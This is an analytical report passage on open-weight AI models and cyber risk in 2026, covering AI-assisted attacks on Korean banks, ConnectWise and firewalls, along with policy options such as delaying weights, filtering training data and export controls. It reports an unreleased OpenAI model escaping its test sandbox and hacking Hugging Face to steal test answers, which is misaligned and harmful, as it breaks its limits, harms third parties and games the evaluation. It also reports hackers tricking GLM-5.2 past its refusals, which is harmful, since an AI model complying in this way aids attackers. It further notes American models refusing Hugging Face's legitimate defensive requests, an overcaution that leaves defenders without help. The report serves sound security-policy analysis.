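Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of national security systems to replace their encryption faster. Besides the published papers, the agency was responding to private warnings from AI companies about discoveries that put existing systems at risk, according to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. The NSA did not name the companies or the encryption methods. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that the warnings came from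 separate, unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December, leading AI developers and other large companies jointly urged everyone to move to quantum-resistant encryption.

American agencies said these findings affect some systems in use, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026). But the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is without knowing which systems the agencies mean. Nothing public suggests that anyone can now read ordinary bank or message traffic.

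The timetable is still a concern. Earlier in 2026, an executive order gave American federal agencies until 2030, instead of 2035, to finish the change, and Google is aiming for 2029. Even these faster plans take about three or four years, many times longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models. The NSA also warned that some equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole working life, so owners may have to replace the equipment.

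Officials now want systems that can switch encryption methods without being rebuilt. The Anthropic result shows why, since it concerns the standards that organisations are moving to. The panel of cryptographers advised organisations to continue the move but to combine methods based on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break them all.

Encryption differs from a software flaw in another way. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and a new standard can't protect a copy that someone has already taken. A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca captures the problem. If data must stay secret for *S* years, replacing the encryption takes *M* years, and a practical attack is *A* years away, some data is at risk when

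*S* + *M* > *A*.

An agency might finish the change in 2030 but send a file under the old encryption just before then. If the file must stay secret for 20 years, the old encryption has to hold until 2050.

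## What has happened since strong hacking models became downloadable?

Attackers have used open-weight models in real break-ins, including at South Korean banks about a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The documented harm is mainly stolen data and disruption at particular companies. In most cases, investigators don't know which model the attacker used, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm depended on open-weight models.

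### From forum talk to attacks on banks

Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals, Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some told the model that they wanted to protect their company from brute-force attacks. Others got it to explain how to bypass its own limits. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-written attack code researchers had seen was poor, and that criminals' skill at using models on a large scale lagged behind their ambition.

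The clearest case of an open-weight model being used in a damaging attack came that autumn. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions between late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that coordinates AI agents to probe and break into a network. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) lists the models involved as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6.

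At least nine banks were targeted, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). In early counts, Shinhan Bank found about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, as Lee (2026) reported in *[EXPLAINER] How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and it is unclear which steps GLM-5.3 carried out, so the case doesn't show that the attack needed a model as strong as GLM-5.3.

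ARTEX's developer responded by withdrawing the program from public release, but it had already spread. On 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused it, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet. Microsoft gives "Typhoon" names to Chinese groups and "Sleet" names to North Korean ones. According to Microsoft, the six groups used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as scouting networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications.

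One of the six, the Chinese government-aligned group Storm-0940, was behind October's attack on ConnectWise, which sells software for managing companies' computers. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen credentials from ConnectWise's backup service to get into its customers' systems, making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. In several of its attacks, the group went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Most attempts failed, but Microsoft said the group gained a lasting foothold at many organisations. The evidence in Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* is consistent with this account and suggests that a person was steering automated scripts.

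ARTEX works with any model, and Greig doesn't say which one the attackers used. They relied on stolen credentials and speed, so they may not have needed the exploit-building skill that made Mythos Preview alarming. Open-weight models' lag on exploit tests is a poor guide to when such attacks become possible.

### Flaws, attacks and harm in "Black October"

Many serious flaws and breaches became public in the week of 21 October, which some called "Black October". The worst flaws were a pair in PHP, the programming language that much of the web runs on. Known as PHP2Shell, they could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that a leak had forced emergency fixes. GitLab, which makes software for managing programming projects, disclosed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*,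 also lists some Linux vulnerabilities that someone had posted in the wrong group chat.

Much of this news came from defenders' work. OpenAI's models had reportedly found the PHP flaws in August, and those who knew kept them secret until a fix was ready. That account comes from Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a newsletter, so its details may be unreliable. It cites Joshua Achiam's estimate that only about 4 of 16 major incidents had happened that week, while the others were older discoveries that became public at the same time. It also reports that newly catalogued vulnerabilities had risen from about 4,000 a month in April to 15,000. That increase could be good news if developers repair the flaws and users install the fixes before attackers exploit them.

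Some attackers broke in before defenders had installed the fix. The PHP fix came out on 21 October, and on 25 October the Israeli security company Dream observed a suspected Chinese attacker using PHP2Shell to take over firewalls. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), a search turned up about 19,000 firewalls with exposed management pages, of which about 5,000 revealed their software version. The attacker narrowed these to 240 targets, then combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw disclosed in May and gained full control of 25. Three were in a network linked to the US government, where the attacker then extracted credentials.

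The evidence for other attacks was weaker. Palo Alto Networks reported that someone had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency. It then withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how the attacker got in, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). Another security company, CYFIRMA, saw suspected North Korean hackers scanning 216 vulnerable servers, which is preparation for an attack.

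Alpine Linux, an operating system project, rebuilt its GitLab server after an attempted attack. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026), the project had installed GitLab's update but was still exposed because the flaw was in a separate component, the programming language Ruby. A count of installed updates would not have revealed this exposure.

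The largest reported harms from that week have no clear connection to PHP2Shell or to AI. Le Fil IA lists a breach of 321,810 accounts at the hosting company Zeabur, which then decided to close, and an exposure of patient data at Quest Diagnostics, an American laboratory company. Attributing every flaw and breach in Black October to AI would therefore greatly exaggerate the damage it caused.

### Why investigators rarely know which model an attacker used

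A victim can see the commands that reach its network, but not the model that wrote them, which runs elsewhere. In the attack on the European agency, labels around each batch of commands suggested that an AI agent would read the results, but many different models could have produced those labels.

An accident at OpenAI showed that the victim of an AI attack may be unable to identify the model used. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that the model was "still not known". Five days later, OpenAI said the model was its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). During a security test, the unreleased model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. OpenAI could identify the model because it was running on OpenAI's systems. If an attacker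 runs an open-weight model privately, no developer has records to check.

Investigators mostly learn more when attackers leave files exposed, as the Korean banks' attacker did. Dream similarly found nearly 1,400 files from an attack on Taiwan's government, in which hackers took more than 2,500 personnel records. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says the hackers used open-source AI models. But the tools Dream identified, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks (programs that let a model plan and use other software), which can also run on closed models. TechRadar points out that Dream did not identify the model or publish technical evidence that others could check. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack.

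Headlines can also mislead in the other direction. Some reports linked the Korean attacks to Claude because the attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) explains that some of the attacker's Claude Code sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6.

| Attack in 2026 | AI tools investigators found | Still unclear |
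|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's government, reported in August | Hermes and OpenClaw | Which model ran them |
| South Korean banks, September–October | ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash; GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code | Which model did what |
| ConnectWise, October | ARTEX | Which model ran it |
| 25 firewalls, October | An attack program set up for DeepSeek and Kimi models; Claude Code | Whether any of them built the exploit |

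Even when investigators can identify the open-weight model used in an attack, the attacker may not have downloaded it. CrowdStrike thinks the Korean banks' attacker reached DeepSeek through a reseller. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that other attackers have built an agent that hijacks companies' exposed AI models and uses them to steal credentials. Investigators who trace such an attack to the model may find only another victim.

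Public cases probably undercount careful attackers who run models privately, because those attackers leave the least evidence. The cases may also overcount the use of open-weight models when reporters confuse a model with the free software around it.

### Attackers used closed models first

In November 2025, seven months before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. They attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases, according to Taipei Times (2025). Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80–90% of the operation, as The Asia Business Daily's *Hacking Attacks Automated by AI Advancements* reported. Anthropic's safeguards didn't prevent the first break-ins, but they allowed it to intervene after it noticed the campaign in September. It moved to shut the campaign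 down and notified the victims.

A hacker whom Palo Alto Networks investigated in 2026 tried both Chinese and American models, but mainly used a DeepSeek model running in Hermes. In a session on 7 May, before GLM-5.2's release, the agent worked by itself after the first instruction. It searched for known flaws, downloaded public exploit code and looked for vulnerable servers. When one flaw proved unusable, it picked another. All its attacks failed because the targets' settings didn't meet the exploits' requirements.

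The same hacker had more success with manual attacks, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. A closed model may have helped with these. The hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, full access to the folders used to develop the exploits, but the chat logs are missing. OpenAI said its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign. Palo Alto Networks thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek for the autonomous attacks because it was the most permissive option.

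The hacker used that model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have monitored the requests. Getting the model to comply seems to have mattered more to the hacker than keeping the requests private. This weakens the case for worrying mainly about downloads, since a model whose developer publishes no weights but enforces few rules could be just as useful to such an attacker.

### Was GLM-5.2 the real emergency?

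The security researcher Joshua Saxe sees the privacy that GLM-5.2 gives attackers as the main danger. In late June, he argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers had avoided the best models partly because developers keep records. Even someone who created fake accounts and tricked a model into helping would leave evidence of their methods and targets. Attackers could train GLM-5.2 to stop refusing, then run long hacking jobs privately on eight high-end chips. He expected criminals to start selling access to such models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

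The American government's order had just made Mythos 5 unavailable to defenders. Saxe thought this was backwards, because Anthropic's staff could watch for misuse of Mythos and nobody could do that for GLM-5.2. He wanted to get the best models to defenders and security companies quickly, even if some attackers also got access.

In the same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

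Saxe overstated GLM-5.2's ability if he meant writing exploits. He cited reports that it was about as good as GPT-5.5, but CAISI found that it scored about half as much on ExploitBench. His argument is stronger for long, routine attack work, because the ARTEX campaigns show how much damage automation can do there. It is harder to say whether privacy was the obstacle he thought it was. The attackers in the best-documented cases used hosted models for much of their work, but attackers who ran a model themselves would be the hardest to catch.

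### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert took almost the opposite position in early October. He argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that the effect would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold and that little had visibly changed in the month since its release.

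In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) later collected the April warnings he was answering. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said "it would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that such capabilities might soon spread to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", with attackers gaining previously unknown exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth". Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the other two.

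Events could refute some of these warnings more easily than others. "Could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome, while Wiblin and Mowshowitz predicted something people would notice. But all three warnings were about Mythos in the spring of 2026, and Lambert tested them in the autumn with a different model, GLM-5.3. It was weaker than Mythos Preview at completing exploits, and some defenders had nearly five months to prepare before its release. September may have been quiet partly because restricting Mythos worked.

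But this can't be the whole explanation. Maintainers of open-source software had fixed only a small share of the flaws Claude found, so attackers with GLM-5.3 still had plenty to look for. If they did little damage, something besides a lack of flaws was probably limiting them. Lambert gives the example of Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, which required victims to visit a malicious website. An attacker with a working exploit still has to get people to the site and then find a use for the stolen files.

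A quiet month is also a short test. If disasters happened at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years would be

*e*^(−*rt*).

If disasters happened once a year on average, the chance of none in the first month would be about 92%, and the chance of none by 30 October, 63 days after GLM-5.3's release, would be 84%. If they happened once a month, the chance of none in those 63 days would be only 13%. Two months without a disaster are therefore good evidence against a monthly rate, but almost no evidence against a yearly one.

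Black October came soon after Lambert's original post. On 30 October, he wrote that he largely stood by the post but was "nervous about it", and that he was not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He still saw a difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and thought the trouble had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had described a new period of instability without predicting disaster.

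In April, Lambert had been more cautious about this case. His Interconnects newsletter post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, said that an open-weight model at Mythos's level raised a more nuanced question than earlier scares, because the danger to computer systems was real and present.

The evidence so far fits "acceleration" better than "disaster". In Microsoft's account of ARTEX, for example, the groups used the program to do familiar things faster. But acceleration can still be serious, as it was for ConnectWise's customers. And the evidence from autumn doesn't show that a release in April, before any of the Mythos fixes, would have gone as well.

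### Do open models help defenders as much as attackers?

Those who think so often cite Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's escaped model. *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack after American models had refused to help. Willison thinks the incident is strong evidence that unequal access to models is hurting efforts to secure software.

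In SaferAI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish its benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none. An investigator who needs to analyse attack code may run into the same refusals.

Hugging Face immediately needed a capable model that wouldn't refuse its requests. A closed model could also have met that need, but only for organisations that had joined a vetting programme, such as OpenAI's Daybreak, before an attack. Another advantage of open weights is that no company or government can withdraw them. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign users' access to Mythos 5 in June, defenders abroad who already had an open-weight model could keep using it.

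In a larger example, Z.ai reported in August that it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Their severity is less clear, because SC Media describes 1,097 as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. As with Anthropic's scan, the total doesn't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

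Z.ai published its count two weeks before it released GLM-5.3's weights. The count shows that the model can help defenders, but Z.ai didn't need to release the weights to get that result. Z.ai also began offering to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which a closed developer can also do. The defensive benefit of releasing the weights is what other people find and fix with their own copies, and the count doesn't measure that.

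Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, The Next Web reported. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. He thinks developers shouldn't publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

Delangue is right about defences that are easy to copy, because if Hugging Face discovers how to recognise an attack, it can share the method with everyone who has the staff to use it. But Papadatos is right about organisations without such staff, since GLM-5.2 does little to help a hospital install updates sooner. Open weights therefore seem to help skilled defenders about as much as skilled attackers, while organisations without security staff face more attacks and gain less. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge the benefits for defenders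 but conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors".

### How much harm do open-weight models add?

Much of this dispute is about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it.

Counting every attack that uses a new open-weight model can greatly overstate how many breaches the model adds. Suppose attackers use such a model in 30 serious breaches in a month. If they could have carried out 24 of those with closed models, older open-weight models or ordinary hacking tools, the new model added six. If defenders used it to prevent four others, its net effect was two additional breaches.

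The Korean bank attacks show how hard it is to measure one model's contribution. They involved GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 and a DeepSeek model, so to estimate what GLM-5.3 added, investigators would need to know what the attacker could have done with the other two alone. As in biology, a model's marginal contribution also depends on which models are already available.

Better incident reports would help most. Investigators could record which model an attacker used, how the attacker accessed it and which steps the model carried out, and say so when they don't know. The reports would also need to cover a representative sample of attacks, since the cases discovered through exposed files probably involve unusually careless attackers. Resellers and cloud companies have some of the missing records.

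Attack trends could also help. The share of flaws that attackers exploit within a week of a fix, compared before and after an open-weight release, is a better measure than raw counts, which would mislead because they rise with the number of flaws disclosed. If attackers exploit 1% of newly disclosed flaws, a rise in disclosures from 4,000 to 15,000 a month increases the number exploited from 40 to 150, even if the attackers' tools haven't improved. But closed models improve at the same time, so even a clear jump in the share wouldn't prove that the open-weight model caused it.

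Researchers could randomly assign people of similar skill to attack a cyber range with an open-weight model, a closed model with its normal safeguards, or no AI. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the missing safeguards matter. In a matching trial, researchers could give small security teams the same tools and count the flaws they fix. Together, the trials would test the claim that open models help attackers and defenders equally, though neither would predict how many real criminals will attack.

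Both sides would also have to agree on what would prove them wrong, and they could use Lambert's distinction to decide. His view is wrong if attackers use an open-weight model to bring down a power grid or a hospital network in a way they couldn't have managed without it. If nothing like that happens by early 2028, the end of the 18 hard months that Anthropic's deputy security chief expected, the predictions of disaster will have been too strong.

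## What could lengthen the head start or make its end safer?

Faster repair and earlier access for defenders look more promising than any way of delaying open-weight models. Most attempts at delay gain days or weeks, and the stronger ones depend on decisions by Chinese companies or their government.

### Holding back the weights

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 while selected partners tested the model and the company worked on its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying a model's weights.

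The two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was only slightly longer than usual. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's after 12 days. Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, during those two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Z.ai's delay lengthened the head start that began with Mythos Preview from 129 days to 143, but few repairs can be finished in 14 days. A browser with weekly updates can take up to seven days to ship a finished fix, so its maker has about a week to find and repair a flaw. A company that uses Windows Autopatch needs 11 days to install a fix, which leaves Microsoft three days for everything else. Open-source maintainers took an average of two weeks just to fix the severe flaws that Anthropic reported.

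Two weeks is long enough for some outside testing. AISI and CAISI ran part of their tests on Kimi K3 before its weights came out. But CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, nearly three weeks after the model became available to download. Testing can prevent harm only if the results arrive before the weights are published and the developer is willing to act on them. Z.ai could have made the release conditional on a result, such as maintainers fixing the most serious of the 2,436 flaws its models had found.

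Strengthening an open-weight model's refusals is a poor use of the head start. The US standards agency NIST (2026) points out that users who run the model themselves can get around its refusals, however well the model resists trick questions.

A developer loses little from a short delay, because it can sell access to the model while nobody else can run it. It would lose more from a delay of several months, because a rival might publish a better model in the meantime. The rival's release would also end the benefit to defenders. A long delay therefore works only if all the leading open-weight developers agree to it.

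### Removing dangerous material from training

Moonshot tried to make the published model itself less dangerous. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model's hacking ability kept rising during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data used midway through training and in the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

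Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal and with the older Kimi K3. Each model had three attempts to build a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The models received the source code and a short hint, and the programs ran with their usual protections on. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and Kimi K3 33.3%.

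Removing the data therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, or about a quarter if we measure progress by the logarithm of the odds of success. Moonshot announced the two models 99 days apart. At that pace, the removal set the model's hacking ability back by two to four weeks.

Even that may overstate the protection, because attackers can choose another model. Constantin reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. AISI also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges despite the missing data.

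Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot also says Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed this rule, defenders could count on some head start. But the rule would allow ever more dangerous open-weight models as closed ones improve, whether or not defenders have finished their work.

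Filtering has worked better in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest version of the filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, a little over 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, they used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

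On one of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on general knowledge, including school and college biology, did not noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood this far better than other safeguards, which attackers can usually undo within a few hundred steps.

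This is good evidence of protection against an attacker with a small budget. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a determined group could do much more of it. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a larger model might relearn faster.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the missing information. The filtered models then answered about as well as the others. A second technique, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, made models worse at using such passages. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues add that an attacker who can find the right text may not gain much from having a model read it.

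OpenAI's gpt-oss gives a more realistic test. According to the model's documentation, OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. When Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss and gave it a web browser, it still scored about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests.

Filtering did much less in hacking than in biology because building an exploit depends more on understanding how programs work, which a model learns from ordinary code. Dangerous biology depends partly on specific facts from a specialised literature, and a filter can recognise those. Someone with enough practice tasks can also add the specialised hacking skill later, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2's base model into GLM-5.3. Few criminals could do the same, so removing the data still has some value. Filtering is cheap and developers should probably do it, but they still need to decide whether the hacking risk is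 a reason not to publish the model.

### Laws and export controls

Governments can try to slow open-weight developers, as American chip controls do, or restrict what they publish. By the rough formula for computing budgets given earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power is a little under ten months behind if both triple their supply each year. If controls meant the developer's supply only doubled each year, then after one year it would have a fifteenth of the leader's computing power and trail by about 13 months. Chip controls can therefore lengthen the lag, but they work slowly and do nothing about models already released.

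Companies can also evade export controls on chips. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips and distilled Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. If distillation saves followers two-thirds of their computing power, ending it could roughly double the lag. But to end it, AI companies would have to distinguish competitors' requests from customers', and Forkast mentions an earlier Anthropic accusation involving about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

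American rules on publication are still mostly proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major plans by 4 December, and each would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than any recent estimate of the lag.

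Such laws could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model. They would have had no effect on the lag in December 2026, because the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. The White House already has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk. The Next Web reported in August that the framework leaves out open-weight models, even though developers can't withdraw them once they are released. Axios reported the same month that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models.

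The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that offer models in Europe. It excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose such a risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add other models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models…* (2026). Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, so a €15 million fine would be a serious penalty. But a developer can leave the European market, and a fine does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

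China has the most influence over how long the head start lasts and how safely it ends, because its companies publish the leading open-weight models and its officials can act before a model is published. AsiaOne reported that in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The government cited the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems.

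The draft has large gaps. Another AsiaOne report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), says the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and that open-source exports would get simplified licences. The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall a published model. It matters more how strictly officials would review a model before its first release, and whether they would count a general programming model like GLM-5.3 as a hacking tool. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's existing AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

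A country that doesn't control the developer can still regulate the companies that run the model. The attackers in the best-documented cases mostly used hosted models, including DeepSeek's own service. Hosting companies can screen requests, and can now use open-weight filters such as Mistral's Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Screening could improve a lot, since no host stopped Epoch AI from using GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Governments could also require companies that rent out large numbers of chips to check who their customers are.

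Rules like these would make anonymous misuse harder, but they would not stop someone who has their own chips or uses a host abroad. They would also give hosts a reason to inspect customers' data, and many customers chose open-weight models to avoid that. An international agreement to limit the most dangerous releases would do more than any rule a government can impose on its own hosting companies. It would be in China's interest too, because Chinese banks and power companies run much of the same software as everyone else.

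### What restrictions on publication would cost

Publishing weights helps research on safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues could test whether their filters survived retraining because they had the weights, and they published their models so that others could repeat the attacks. Outsiders can't run that kind of experiment on a closed model unless its developer lets them.

Open weights also keep prices down. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and cost $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and cost $2.34. Any company with suitable chips can offer GLM-5.3, so Z.ai can't raise the price much without losing customers. If governments banned open-weight models, the few companies with strong closed ones would face less competition.

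Some users can't accept a closed service at any price. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to another company, and a foreign government may not want its software to depend on a supplier that Washington can order to cut off access. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that this risk is real. Moonshot also argues that open-weight models help defenders examine old software that rarely gets a security review.

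Most of these benefits would survive a narrow rule that covered only models with dangerous abilities. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI supports this kind of limit. But hacking ability grows along with programming ability, as Moonshot found. A fixed limit on exploit-building would at first block only a few models, but within a year or two it might block every good new programming model. Lawmakers would then have to raise the limit or give up much of what makes open-weight models useful. A fixed limit would cause fewer problems in biology, where filters can remove specific knowledge without much harm to the rest of the model.

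### Slowing the frontier

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

A delay like this can shorten the head start. Suppose closed developers would reach a new hacking ability in week 0 and open-weight developers in week 22:

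| Who pauses for six weeks | Closed model has the ability | Open-weight model has it | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 0 | Week 22 | 22 weeks |
| One closed developer, with a rival a week behind it | Week 1 | Week 22 | 21 weeks |
| All closed developers | Week 6 | Week 22 | 16 weeks |
| All developers, closed and open | Week 6 | Week 28 | 22 weeks |

If all closed developers pause for six weeks and nobody else does, open-weight developers use that time to catch up. Defenders then get the new ability later, while attackers still get it on the same date as they would have without the pause.

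In practice, the loss would probably be smaller, because open-weight developers learn from closed models and a pause slows them too. If the pause lasts *d* weeks and delays open-weight developers by a share *s* of that time, a head start of *L* weeks becomes

*L* − (1 − *s*) × *d*.

If half the delay carries over, a six-week pause by all closed developers costs three weeks instead of six.

Anthropic paused alone, so its delay should have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The stronger case for the pause is that Anthropic could use the time to improve security and make its model harder to steal, since theft could end a head start immediately.

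A developer can also delay only the public release of a finished model. In August, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios. If a developer gives selected defenders a finished model before the public, the defenders' head start begins on time and competitors have nothing to distil, but everyone else must wait longer for the model.

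A pause that included open-weight developers would leave the head start at 22 weeks but move its end from week 22 to week 28. The extra six weeks would help with work that doesn't need the newest model, such as installing old fixes or replacing encryption. But the pause would require Chinese companies to take part, and in August they were pressing ahead while some American ones slowed down.

### Fixing things faster

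OpenAI argues in its April plan that AI capable of hacking will "almost certainly" become available worldwide. If so, any delay is temporary, and defenders gain most from reducing the time they need to prepare.

Giving defenders earlier access is the quickest change to make. Glasswing partners had up to 143 days with Mythos Preview's abilities before GLM-5.3 came out, while most other defenders had at most 61 days with the filtered public version. Giving more of them access at the start could have added up to 82 days, nearly six times what Z.ai's delay added. But more accounts mean more chances for theft or misuse. Governments and security companies could reduce that risk by running the models for organisations that lack the staff to do so safely. OpenAI has begun making arrangements with governments, including those of Australia, Japan and Poland, as Axios reported in *OpenAI rolls out more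 capable version of cyber model* (2026).

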